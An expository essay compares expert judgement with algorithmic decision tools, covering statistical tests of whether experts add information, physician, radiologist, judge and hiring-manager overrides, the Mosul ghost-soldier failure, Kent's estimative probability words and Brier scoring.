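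Now consider a second expert who has no information about *U* and predicts only sign(*X*) plus noise. With the same numbers, her expected squared error is also 2.67, because the first expert's all-or-nothing use of *U* adds exactly as much error as it removes. Although the two experts are equally accurate, only the first expert's predictions are useful to someone who already has *X*.

### Swapping the predictions

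Nobody has a record of *U* in practice, so a test has to work without it. Alur and colleagues start from the null hypothesis, the claim that the test tries to reject, that the expert adds nothing. This means that once we know the features, her prediction and the outcome are independent:

$$H_0: \; Y \perp \hat{Y} \mid X$$

Suppose two garrisons are identical in every recorded feature: each has 600 defenders, five days of ammunition and medium training. The officer predicted that the first would hold and the second would pull out. If she used only those features, plus some random noise, she could just as easily have made the opposite predictions, so swapping them should not reduce accuracy on average. Swapping will tend to reduce accuracy if she also used relevant information that the features don't capture.

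The test applies this idea to a whole record of cases:

1. Sort the cases into pairs whose features are identical, or as close as possible.
2. Toss a coin for each pair, and on heads exchange the expert's two predictions. Leave the features and outcomes alone.
3. Calculate the loss, meaning a measure of total error such as the number of wrong predictions, for the real record and for the swapped one.
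4. Repeat the second and third steps many times and find how often a swapped record has a lower loss than the real one. Settle ties by a coin toss.

In symbols, with *D*₀ as the real record, *D*₁ to *D*<sub>K</sub> as the swapped ones and *F* as the loss:

$$\tau_K = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}\left[F(D_k) \lesssim F(D_0)\right]$$

The bracket counts as 1 when the swapped record is better, 0 when it is worse, and 0 or 1 with equal chance when they tie. The result, *τ*, serves as a *p-value*, which is roughly the probability that an expert with no extra information would have done this well by luck. If only 3 swapped records in 1,000 beat the real one, luck is a poor explanation for the expert's performance.

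The test requires neither a model of how the expert thinks nor a particular algorithm to compare her with. Any algorithm has to treat two cases with identical features alike, so an expert who can reliably tell them apart must be using information beyond those features. The test works whether she is responding to a cue she cannot name or has simply asked somebody a question. It could therefore address whether Goldberg's clinicians noticed anything beyond the eleven test scores, a question his equations left open.

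### Doctors and a bleeding score

Alur and colleagues tried the test on 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three American hospitals between 2014 and 2018 with acute bleeding in the stomach or gut. Physicians must decide quickly whether to admit such patients. A standard aid is the *Glasgow-Blatchford score*, which converts nine characteristics, including blood pressure, pulse, haemoglobin and whether the patient has fainted, into a number from 0 to 23. According to guidelines, patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home. The researchers treated admission as a prediction that the patient would have a bad outcome, defined as needing an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, dying within 30 days, or going home and having to return within 30 days. About 42 per cent of the patients had a bad outcome.

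| Rule for admission | Patients admitted | Accuracy | Patients with bad outcomes who were admitted | Other patients sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians' own decisions | 86% | 0.55 | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 0 | 88% | 0.53 | 99% | 19% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 0.60 | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 0.66 | 97% | 43% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 0.79 | 73% | 84% |

The most accurate threshold, admitting patients with a score above 7, got 79 per cent of cases right, against 55 per cent for the physicians. That comparison is unfair to the physicians, because accuracy treats a needless night in hospital as just as bad as sending home a patient who is bleeding dangerously. The most accurate threshold would have sent home more than a quarter of the patients who went on to have a bad outcome. A threshold low enough to catch 99 per cent of these patients, as the physicians did, gets 53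 per cent of cases right. The physicians' low accuracy therefore came from admitting many patients needlessly to avoid sending home those in danger, rather than simply from poor prediction. We cannot tell from the accuracy figures alone whether they also knew anything that was not in the score.

The swapping test can show whether experts use information that a model lacks. In its smallest version, Alur and colleagues took 100 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine inputs. Swapping the physicians' decisions within a pair can change the number of mistakes only if the two patients had different outcomes and the physicians made different decisions about them. That was true of only six pairs. In five of these, the physicians had admitted the right patient, so a swap would increase the number of mistakes. In the other, they had admitted the wrong patient, so a swap would reduce it.

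If the physicians had no extra information, each of the six pairs was equally likely to come out right or wrong. That makes 2⁶ = 64 equally likely patterns. The real record has one pair wrong. Only one pattern is better, the one with all six right. Six patterns tie with the real record, because the single mistake could fall in any of the six pairs. Half the ties count as better, so

$$\tau = \frac{1 + \tfrac{6}{2}}{64} = \frac{4}{64} = 0.0625$$

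Alur and colleagues report 0.061, a small gap that would be expected from using 1,000 random swaps instead of listing all the patterns. On its own, this result is weak evidence. A stricter convention that counts every tie against the physicians would give 7/64, or about 0.11.

The evidence becomes very strong with 1,000 pairs of identical patients, where 42 swaps raise the loss and 2 lower it. The study reports a p-value below 0.001, the lowest that 1,000 random swaps can show, but the same hand calculation puts the chance of luck producing such a lopsided result at about one in 18 billion. The result also doesn't depend on how one weighs the two kinds of mistake, because every swap that changes the loss either adds one missed patient and one needless admission or removes one of each.

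Alur and colleagues repeated the test with the exact laboratory values and vital signs, because the physicians might only have been using the recorded data in finer detail than the score does. The score groups haemoglobin into six bands, for example, while a physician sees the exact figure. Among 1,000 pairs, 36 swaps raised the loss and 6 lowered it, which still clearly favours the physicians. The result is approximate because no two patients matched exactly on these values, but the pairs were very close.

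The way the study recorded outcomes raises a harder problem. An admitted patient who had an urgent procedure counted as a bad outcome. The same patient, if sent home, would have counted only after dying or returning to the same hospital group within 30 days. Admission could therefore make a bad outcome more likely to appear in the data, which would look like foresight by the physician. Sending a patient home would also wrongly count as correct if the patient then sought help elsewhere. Alur and colleagues point out that a separate specialist usually decides on the procedure, and that they could observe most returns. This considerably reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The physicians probably did have extra information. One obvious candidate is the use of blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely. The score doesn't include them and a patient's record may not mention them,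 but a physician can ask about them.

A very small p-value does not measure how valuable the extra information is. Only 44 of the 1,000 pairs provided any evidence about whether the physicians used such information, largely because they admitted nearly every patient.

### Cases that look alike to a class of algorithms

It would also help an organisation to know which cases to show its experts. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) examined this question using the same patients. Sorting 2,893 of them by the nine inputs to the score gave 669 groups of patients with identical inputs, most with only a handful of members. At the usual 5 per cent significance level, about 33 of the 669 groups would appear significant by chance alone, so there was no reliable way to pick out the groups in which physicians did well.

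Their way round this is to require less than identical inputs. One first chooses a class of algorithms, *F*, that it would be practical to use. A set of cases *S* is then *algorithmically indistinguishable* if no algorithm in the class is much use for telling the outcomes apart within it:

$$\left|\operatorname{Cov}\left(f(X), Y \mid X \in S\right)\right| \le \alpha \quad \text{for every } f \in F$$

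Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together, and *α* is a small tolerance. Predicting the average outcome for every member of such a set works almost as well as using the best algorithm in the class. If the expert's predictions still vary with the outcomes inside the set, they contain information that no algorithm in the class captures.

The covariance between *Y* and the expert's predictions, *Ŷ*, also gives a minimum for how much those predictions can improve accuracy. Within the set, fitting a straight line to her predictions reduces the average squared error by Cov(*Y*, *Ŷ*)² divided by their variance. Predictions between 0 and 1 have a variance of at most one quarter, so the improvement over any algorithm in the class is at least 4 Cov(*Y*, *Ŷ*)² − 2*α*. The 2*α* is subtracted because the algorithms may have some predictive value within the set.

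Suppose 50 of the 100 patients in a set will have a bad outcome, and no algorithm in the class can tell which. A physician admits 30 of those 50 and 20 of the others. The covariance is 0.30 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05, so the guaranteed improvement is 4 × 0.05² = 0.01, which lowers the squared error from 0.25 to 0.24. This reduction is small, even though most people would say the physician has useful information.

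The result was similar for the real patients. Alur and colleagues used the class of all *regression trees* up to three questions deep, which are short chains of yes-or-no questions about the features that end in a prediction. This divided the patients into seven sets. On 724 patients held back for testing, the physicians' decisions were still correlated with the outcomes within these sets, so the physicians appeared to know something that no such tree could find. But adding their decisions to the prediction lowered the average squared error only from 0.1442 to 0.1362, which was not statistically significant.

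The sets can also be used to decide when to ask for a physician's opinion. One policy would consult physicians only on the set in which their judgement added most, and automate 86 per cent of the decisions. Among patients who did not need to be in hospital, it would cut the share admitted from 77.0 to 53.6 per cent. But it would catch only 97.4 per cent of the bad outcomes, below the 99 per cent minimum in clinical guidelines. The test cannot show whether the reduction in admissions justifies missing that many bad outcomes, because that is a question of value.

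*Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) applied the same approach to chest X-rays, comparing three radiologists with eight leading algorithms from a public competition at diagnosing a collapsed lung on 500 images. Overall, neither group was clearly better. But in 148 cases (29.6 per cent), all eight algorithms diagnosed a collapsed lung, and on those cases all three radiologists' diagnoses correlated better with the correct answer than any algorithm's did.

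This standard is easier to meet than it sounds. An algorithm that gives every patient in the set a positive diagnosis has a correlation of zero within it, so any skill beats it. The published rates imply that 106 of the 148 patients had the condition, so a positive diagnosis every time is right in 106 cases. Two of the radiologists were right in 107 cases and the third in 97. They correctly identified between 8 and 20 of the 42 healthy patients, all of whom the algorithms had misdiagnosed, but they missed between 7 and 29 of the sick ones. The radiologists plainly had some information that the algorithms lacked. Following their diagnoses instead would have helped only if a false alarm was about as bad as a missed diagnosis, or worse.

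The "correct answer" was the majority vote of five other radiologists, which also matters because a radiologist who shares her profession's habits will tend to agree with that vote even when the profession is wrong. Testing intelligence analysts against the later verdict of other analysts has the same problem.

The radiologists saw only the X-ray, as the algorithms did, so whatever information they added was in the image. These eight algorithms failed to extract it, but a better one might. The result for the bleeding patients is different, because there physicians distinguished between people whose inputs to the score were the same.

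The third example falls between the other two. People looked at photographs of groups who had just tried to solve an escape-room puzzle and guessed whether each group had succeeded. An algorithm that used 33 features extracted from the photographs, such as the number of people and their ages, was right 72.2 per cent of the time, compared with 67.3 per cent for the best set of human judges. Yet human guesses were still informative within each set of photographs that regression trees up to five questions deep could not distinguish. The people saw the whole photograph, so their extra information was recorded there, but nobody had made it into a feature. Software that can process the image itself might pick it up.

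### Running the test in a headquarters

A military staff that wanted to test its experts this way would need many cases. In simulations by Alur and colleagues with 1,200 cases, an expert who ordered 60 per cent of pairs correctly had about an 80 per cent chance of being detected. With 200 cases, she had to order about 75 per cent correctly to have the same chance. The simulations made detection easier because the two outcomes in every pair differed. Among the first 100 pairs of hospital patients, only six contributed to the test. The army with records of twelve sieges could form at most six pairs, and at the hospital's rate it would need about 200 sieges to get six informative pairs.

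The cases also have to be alike. Two patients with the same nine inputs are easy to find among thousands, but sieges differ in terrain, season, weapons and politics. Poor matching weakens the test and can also make it detect expertise that isn't there. Alur and colleagues simulated 500 cases with three features and an expert who knew nothing beyond them. When they forced every case into a pair, however poor the match, the test wrongly detected extra information every time. Similarly, if a staff paired a garrison of 600 with one of 1,200, an officer who had only looked at the headcount would seem to have private insight.

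This rules out most strategic judgements, though not all military ones. Units repeatedly have to judge whether a stretch of road is mined, whether a radar track is hostile or whether a damaged vehicle will be ready by morning. They could test these judgements by recording each prediction, along with the data available at the time, before the outcome is known. The test assumes that predictions do not change what happens, so units would have to watch for those that do. If a sergeant says that a road is mined and the convoy takes another route, nobody finds out whether she was right. If the intelligence officer predicts that a garrison will hold, the brigade may bring up artillery, which may cause the garrison to leave. Her prediction would then count as wrong even if it was sound when she made it.

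Failing to reject the null hypothesis is weaker evidence than rejecting it. The expert may have nothing to add, or there may be too few pairs to tell. She may also know something useful that her predictions don't reflect, perhaps because the form asked only for a yes or no. The test also averages over many ordinary cases, so it reveals little about the rare ones in which an expert overrides a model because something exceptional has happened. Rejecting the null hypothesis doesn't guarantee that the expert and the model will do better together than either would alone, since someone still has to find a way to combine them.

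The test will become harder to run as tools take in more information. With nine inputs, many patients have identical values. If a tool also takes in photographs, intercepted messages and the full text of patrol reports, no two cases will match, and the staff will have to group cases by similarity or into sets defined by a class of algorithms. Richer inputs leave the expert less to add, but they also make it harder for her to prove that she still adds anything.

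If an expert passes the test, that is a reason to keep her involved for now, but it does not show that her judgement resists quantification. The test detects information that is missing from the model's features, and people can often add that information. If a hospital suspects that its physicians' advantage comes from asking about blood thinners, it can put that question on the admission form, add the answers to the data and run the test again on new patients. If the advantage disappears, it came from that one unrecorded fact. If it persists, the hospital can interview the physicians about particular pairs of patients whom they told apart, as the researchers did with the neonatal nurses, and look for another feature to add.

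## Context, exceptions and novelty

A hospital can add a question about blood thinners to its admission form, but the next patient may be unusual in a way that the new form also leaves out. Many critics of decision tools claim that relevance is *open-ended*, meaning that no finite list of features contains everything that could matter in the next case. This is largely true of lists, but it doesn't imply, as many people think, that experts should be free to depart from a model whenever a case seems exceptional.

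### The professor's broken leg

Paul Meehl gave the standard example of an exception that a formula misses in his 1954 book. Suppose a formula predicts from a professor's habits that he will probably go to the cinema tonight, and we then learn that he has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would drop the prediction, although the formula doesn't take broken legs into account.

A "broken leg" feature would cover this professor but not one who is snowed in. A record of several hundred evenings might also contain no broken legs, leaving no data from which to estimate the feature's weight. People manage without the data because they know what a trip to the cinema involves. Even if the list of features were complete, thirty yes-or-no features would allow more than a billion combinations, and an army will have seen almost none of them. Simple formulas avoid this problem by assuming that each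 feature counts for about the same whatever the others are. A broken leg violates that assumption because it makes the professor's fondness for films irrelevant.

However, the example makes overriding look easier to justify than it often is, because anyone can check whether the leg is broken and nobody disputes how that affects the man's evening. When an intelligence officer suspects a bluff, others can't easily check the suspicion and may disagree about what it implies.

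The facts a decision tool can consider also depend heavily on the form of its input. A formula with nine fixed fields has no input for a broken leg. A language model can take in a sentence about one without a dedicated field, because people have written so much about broken legs, but somebody still has to notice the leg and report it. The open-ended range of relevant facts therefore limits what designers can list in advance more than it limits what software can take in.

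### A lawful target

Military ethics has a harder version of the problem in "naked soldier" cases, where a person may lawfully shoot an enemy soldier but hesitates on seeing him bathing or enjoying the sunshine. Wood and Rebera (2026) argue in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that a targeting system could identify such a man correctly and still miss the reasons for sparing him, because it "cannot possibly be trained on every factor" that might bear on the decision. They add that something can stop a person from shooting even if they were not looking for a reason to stop.

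Builders could train image software to label a man as bathing, but they would then have to think of the man reading a letter and the man hanging out his washing, so the problem of listing exceptions in advance remains. The difficulty is also evaluative. Unlike a broken leg, bathing need not change any prediction, since the soldier is still a combatant and may be back at his gun within the hour. But it changes some people's view of what they ought to do. Two soldiers at the same window could disagree about whether to fire, and no later event would show which of them was right. Wood and Rebera leave open whether such killing is permissible.

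They also hold that the human abilities involved cannot be codified, since otherwise somebody would probably have coded them into a system. This argument is weak because, when Polanyi wrote about recognising faces, the same reasoning would have implied that face recognition could not be codified, and software can now recognise faces.

In *Artificial Intelligence in War*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) quote a related remark by the Prussian general and military theorist Carl von Clausewitz, who denied that any model of the art of war could support a commander at all times, because "talent and genius operate outside the rules". This may well describe great commanders, but it is less useful as advice, because bad commanders also operate outside the rules and people tend to recognise genius only after a victory.

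### An enemy who adapts

War is harder to model than medicine because an enemy who learns which signs a model uses can change his behaviour, whereas a bleeding ulcer does not react to a triage score. Clausewitz wrote that in war the will is directed at "an animate object that reacts" (quoted in Johnson, 2022, *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*). Goldfarb and Lindsay expect that if AI becomes good at solving a given problem, a clever adversary will try to change the problem or poison the data from which the system learns.

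Suppose a decision tool has learned from past sieges that garrisons withdraw soon after their officers send their families away. An enemy commander who finds this out can send the families away so that the tool wrongly predicts a withdrawal and the besiegers attack carelessly.

A staff might notice the change from a run of bad predictions, but even ten sieges would take a long time and might not reveal it. If a tool has been right four times in five, five or fewer correct predictions out of ten would be a clear warning, since bad luck would produce that result only about 3 per cent of the time. But if the enemy had reduced the tool to coin-toss guessing, it would still get six or more right in about 38 per cent of such runs.

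The officer who has followed this commander for a year can be fooled by the same trick if the commander knows what she watches for. Her advantage is that she can ask why he would want her to see the families leave, though she may not.

Goldfarb and Lindsay sort military tasks by how plentiful the data are and how difficult the judgement is. They use "judgment" more narrowly than usual, to mean deciding what outcomes are worth. In their view, machines have the advantage in logistics, and people have it in strategy and command, where data are sparse and the judgements difficult. This is convincing for decisions about what is worth fighting for. It does not follow that people also forecast better in strategy and command, since they lack practice there just as machines lack data.

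### Ghost soldiers at Mosul

A model can also fail because an input was false before anyone entered it. In June 2014 the Islamic State captured the Iraqi city of Mosul with barely a fight. According to NDTV (2014), local officials said that 25,000 soldiers and police should have defended the city, but that the real number was at most 10,000. An analysis by the Washington Institute found that absenteeism often left brigades across the country with 2,000 troops instead of 4,000. Some of the absentees were "ghost soldiers", who received half their salary in return for staying away. Gulf News' *Mosul commander was vacationing amid Daesh takeover* describes an unpublished report, based on testimony from at least 92 officials, which found that officers had covered up desertions to pocket the missing men's pay and living expenses.

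Troop numbers are among the easiest things in war to quantify. The Iraqi figures were wrong because the people who supplied them profited from the error, much as American officers in Vietnam gained from inflated body counts. A second source helps only if it is independent of the first. Checking the payroll against spending on soldiers' upkeep might have revealed nothing, because the same officers were pocketing that money too. An unannounced roll-call would have been a better check.

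Rob Solly and Daniel Tarshish, founders of a decision-support consultancy, argue in an opinion piece for the think tank CEPA that AI could not have prevented the disaster, because even the most powerful algorithm produces poor results from poor data. Good data might not have been enough either. *Iraq's phantom army* (Knipp, 2014) retells, and then questions, the familiar account in which the attackers numbered only about 1,200. On that account, even 10,000 defenders would have outnumbered them by more than eight to one. A tool with the correct headcount would probably still have forecast a successful defence, unless it also had some measure of whether the defenders would fight.

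Human judgement did not make up for the bad figures. The Reuters journalists Parker, Coles and Salman report that the province's operational commander expected the attack and asked for reinforcements, but senior officers scoffed. Diplomats who passed on intelligence of an attack were told that Iraqi special forces could handle any scenario. But the evidence on why the city fell is thin. Strachan (2017), in *Factors Behind the Fall of Mosul to ISIL (Daesh) in 2014*, found a small literature, mostly opinion pieces.

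### When overriding pays

Models miss things, then, but people who depart from them make mistakes as well. For yes-or-no decisions there is a simple way to compare the two. To override the model is to choose the other option, so the override is right exactly when the model was wrong. If people override *n* times and the model was wrong in *m* of those cases, they correct *m* decisions and spoil the remaining *n* − *m*. The net gain in correct decisions is

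$$m - (n - m) = 2m - n$$

which is positive only if the model was wrong in more than half of the cases overridden. Suppose a staff overrides its model 100 times. If the model was wrong in 30 of those cases, the staff has corrected 30 decisions and spoiled 70, a net loss of 40. With 60 model errors, it has a net gain of 20.

The same rule applies however accurate the model is, but it is much harder to satisfy when the model is good. If a model is wrong in one case in ten, someone who overrides it at random will be right one time in ten. To break even, she has to pick cases where the model is wrong five times as often as usual.

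When there are more than two options, an override can replace one wrong answer with another. Suppose the model was wrong in 60 of 100 overridden cases, but the officer chose the right course of action in only 35 of those 60. Her overrides corrected 35 decisions but reversed the 40 that the model had got right.

Counting correct decisions also treats all mistakes as equally bad. Suppose a model clears a road and a sergeant overrules it. A mistaken override causes a detour, but wrongly trusting the model may destroy a truck. If hitting a mine is nine times as bad as a needless detour, she should override the model whenever the chance that the road is mined exceeds one in ten. Almost any override can be excused this way afterwards, so a staff should agree on the ratio before it sees the results. The rule doesn't help with the bathing soldier, because there is no agreed count of errors in that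 case.

### Hiring managers and bail judges

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) examined how managers overrode an online hiring test at 15 firms that filled low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. The test graded applicants green, yellow or red. The study counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired, or a red applicant while a green or yellow one did. On average, managers made 22 per cent of the exceptions they could have made. The main measure of success was how long new workers stayed, which mattered to these firms because the median worker left after 99 days and spent the first several weeks in paid training.

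Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. An exception rate one standard deviation higher (about ten percentage points) was associated with stays 6 to 7 per cent shorter. Those managers might have faced weaker green applicants, so Hoffman and colleagues also looked at green applicants whom a manager passed over and who then started work in a later month. If exceptions reflected good private information, the people hired first should have stayed longer. Instead, the passed-over greens stayed about 14 per cent longer than the reds hired ahead of them and about 4 per cent longer than the yellows, although the estimate for yellows is imprecise. The managers did not seem to be accepting shorter stays in return for higher output either, since in the firms that recorded output per hour, those who made more exceptions did not hire noticeably more productive workers.

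The data show hires but not job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had turned him down would wrongly appear to have overruled the test. The result did hold in applicant pools with at least as many green applicants as vacancies, where managers were less likely to run out of green applicants. But the result is an average, and some of the individual exceptions may have been excellent.

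Bail is harder to study, because a judge may depart from an algorithm's recommendation simply by being more lenient. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) therefore compares each judge in a large American city with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. For example, a judge who releases 80 per cent of defendants is compared with a policy of releasing the 80 per cent whom the algorithm rates as safest. Nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released, but the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so the researchers could estimate this from how similar defendants behaved when other judges released them.

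Overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. Nine judges in ten did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the rest did better. Nearly 70 per cent of all the judges would have done better by flipping a coin. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, describes this kind of evidence as suggestive and gives the sample as 62 judges, which would mean that about six beat the algorithm.

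The better judges were no more experienced than the others, and they overrode the algorithm about as often and for similar-looking defendants. To find out what they did differently, Angelova and colleagues built a second algorithm that predicted the judges' decisions from the recorded information, much as Goldberg had done with his clinicians. The weaker judges did worse than the algorithm that imitated them, as most of Goldberg's clinicians had, but the better judges did better, which suggests that they were using something outside the record. In a survey, the better judges attached more importance to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges attached more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial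 release.

Some people recognise exceptions, but seniority is a poor guide to who they are. Their survey answers also suggest that some of the information they use could be recorded on a form.

Newer research on college advising is more favourable to discretion. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes a randomised trial at Georgia State University in which roughly two thirds of advisers' interventions were plausibly aimed at particular students using context the algorithm lacked. This does not show that the interventions helped those students. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of such advising, recommends randomly assigning advisers to students, which would help to separate the effect of advisers' discretion from that of the software. The 2026 paper also cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to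 intervene on its least accurate recommendations. This finding, which is related to automation bias, is worrying because human monitors are most needed in those cases.

None of these studies isolates broken-leg overrides, which are based on a rare fact that anyone can check. Those overrides could be nearly always right even if overrides as a whole do poorly on average across thousands of ordinary cases. A staff could identify them by asking anyone who departs from the model to name the fact it lacked. "The bridge is down" would easily qualify, but the officer's feeling about the garrison would not, so she would need a record of her earlier hunches to support it.

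### What current systems do with unfamiliar cases

Military writers often claim that AI systems reliably break down in new situations, which, if true, would strengthen the case for human discretion. Johnson argued in 2022 that AI could not reliably even complement people in understanding a strategic environment full of novelty. Solly and Tarshish imagine a self-steering drone boat that copes well on the open sea but goes wrong in a crowded marina. Wood and Rebera argue that practical judgement allows insights that AI systems cannot have.

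These writers argue mainly from how such systems are built and trained, not from trials on unfamiliar cases. AI has changed a great deal since 2022, and Solly and Tarshish limit their claim to present systems, allowing that a later generation might innovate as people do. The research from 2025 and 2026 on judges and advisers doesn't settle the question, because it measures what people do with a model's advice. A system also won't necessarily mishandle a factor just because nobody trained it on that factor. Officers aren't trained on every factor either, but they apply general knowledge to new cases, and testing is needed to find out whether a particular AI system can do the same.

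Solly and Tarshish write that a vehicle that meets something unexpected might fail by freezing or by carrying on as though nothing were unusual. Both are dangerous on a road. A decision tool that makes no recommendation does much less harm than a vehicle that freezes, because a person has to decide anyway. A confident recommendation in a case the tool has got wrong is worse than no recommendation, because it looks just like the tool's other recommendations.

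A headquarters could test for this before relying on a tool. Staff could write pairs of case files that differ in one fact not covered by any checklist. In half of the pairs the fact would matter, such as a bridge having collapsed overnight, and in the other half it would not, such as a bridge having been repainted. A good tool would change its recommendation only in the first half, or at least flag those cases for a person to examine. Staff would have to write new files for each test so that the files could not have been in the tool's training data. Experienced officers should work through the same files, because the case for letting them override the tool depends on their doing better than it does.

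## Probabilities for one-off political and military events

When the intelligence officer puts the chance of a bluff at 70 per cent, she is talking about a single siege, in which the garrison will either leave or stay. She can't mean that seventy out of a hundred such sieges ended in a withdrawal. If a probability has to be a frequency, her estimate is meaningless, and so is an estimate that one country is 70 per cent likely to invade another.

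The usual view is that a forecaster's probability describes her belief. If she is 70 per cent sure that a garrison will leave, she would be equally happy to buy or sell, for £70, a ticket that pays £100 if it does. On this reading, which statisticians call Bayesian, a person can attach a probability to an event that happens only once. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, give Greece leaving the eurozone as an example, and point out that governments base their policies on such beliefs.

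Her commander can still check her calibration using her past forecasts, even if they concern events as different as ceasefires, coups and other sieges. If her probabilities have matched how often those events happened, he has some reason to take her next estimate of 70 per cent seriously, even for an event without precedent.

### Kent's odds

Sherman Kent, who sat on the CIA board that approved National Intelligence Estimates, came to want estimates to state odds because of a misunderstanding about Yugoslavia. In March 1951 an estimate concluded that an attack on the country that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later the head of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Kent what odds the board meant. Kent (1964), in *Words of Estimative Probability*, recalls answering that he would put them at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was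 jolted because he had taken the phrase to mean something much less likely. Kent's colleagues on the board had all approved the sentence, but when he asked them for their odds, the answers ranged from 20 to 80 at the low end to 80 to 20 at the high end.

President Kennedy met the same problem ten years later. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) reports that the Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the Bay of Pigs invasion about a 30 per cent chance of success, but told him in a written report that it had "a fair chance". The report's author thought readers would take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable.

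Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a table to fix the meaning of such words. They first attached odds to eleven phrases, but decided that their evidence could not support such fine distinctions. The second version had five grades: "almost certain" (93 per cent, give or take 6), "probable" (75, give or take 12), "chances about even" (50, give or take 10), "probably not" (30, give or take 10) and "almost certainly not" (7, give or take 5). The ranges leave a gap between 12 and 20 per cent, so an analyst who saw a 15 per cent chance of war had no word for it. Kent also noticed that a 30 per cent chance of something important is highly significant, but that calling it "improbable" encourages the reader to forget about it.

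He did not think analysts could give odds for everything. He reserved the word "possible", with no adjective, for matters that were neither certain nor impossible and whose likelihood nobody could estimate.

Kent called his opponents "poets". One of them accused him of giving language a bogus precision. They also argued that many readers were poets too and would miss a careful writer's exact meaning. Kent admitted this and said he deplored it. His table never became standard in his time. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a survey that followed Kent's essay in the same journal, found general agreement on "probable" and some of its equivalents but much disagreement about other expressions. Specialists also had their own usages. Photo interpreters, for example, used "possible" to mean roughly what Kent meant by "probable".

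### The scale analysts use now

American agencies did eventually adopt a scale. As the National Intelligence University recounts, the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the flawed 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes led Congress to demand in 2004 that analysts express uncertainty properly. Intelligence Community Directive 203 followed in 2007. The current version, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the agencies. Analysts who express a likelihood in words must take them from one of two sets:

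| First set | Second set | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

The officer's 70 per cent becomes "likely", which a commander who knows the table reads as between 55 and 80 per cent. If he would attack only when the chance of a withdrawal was above 65 per cent, he cannot tell from the word whether to attack.

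The directive also separates likelihood from *confidence*, meaning how good the basis for a judgement is, and forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. An analyst can say with high confidence that a fair coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads, but she might also give 50 per cent, with low confidence, in a judgement about a garrison she has barely observed. In practice people blur the two. A published assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 American election used none of the scale's terms in its key judgements. The CIA and FBI had "high confidence" that Vladimir Putin had tried to help Donald Trump, and the National Security Agency (NSA) had "moderate confidence". A reader can't tell whether the NSA thought this less likely or thought the evidence weaker.

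### How to score a forecast

The standard measure of accuracy for probabilities is the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome. If *f* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not, then over *N* forecasts

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. Friedman and colleagues give the example of a 60 per cent forecast that Bashar al-Assad would lose the Syrian presidency by the end of 2018. The forecast would have scored 0.16 if he had lost it, but he remained president, so it scored 0.36.

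Now suppose that events of some kind happen 90 per cent of the time. A forecaster who says 0.9 has a squared error of 0.01 when the event happens and 0.81 when it does not, so her average is

$$0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.81 = 0.09$$

One who cautiously says 0.7 does worse:

$$0.9 \times 0.09 + 0.1 \times 0.49 = 0.13$$

If the true frequency is *p* and the forecast is *f*, the average score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)². The first term comes from luck, and no forecaster can reduce it. The second term is smallest when the forecast equals the true frequency, so a forecaster who wants a good score should report what she believes.

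Calibration is only part of forecasting skill. Suppose that 10 out of 100 border crises end in invasion. A forecaster who gives every crisis a 10 per cent chance is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.09 (lower is better), but her forecasts don't show which crises are more dangerous. A second forecaster gives 5 per cent to eighty of the crises, of which four end in invasion, and 30 per cent to the other twenty, of which six do. She is also perfectly calibrated, but she scores 0.08 because she can partly distinguish the more dangerous crises from the rest.

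The formula also shows that vague words do most of their damage when writer and reader have different numbers in mind. If a board member uses "serious possibility" to mean 80 per cent, and such events do happen 80 per cent of the time, a reader who takes it to mean 20 per cent will make forecasts that score 0.36 worse on average than the board member's. Rounding a well-founded 70 per cent to 67.5, the middle of the "likely" band, worsens the average score by less than 0.001.

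### Political experts and a forecasting tournament

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting experts' political forecasts in the 1980s and published the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. He asked 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living to give probabilities that, for example, a country's situation would improve, worsen or stay the same. On average they did about as well as someone who gave every outcome an equal chance, and worse than simple formulas that extended past trends. Experts who drew on many ideas did better than those who relied on one big theory.

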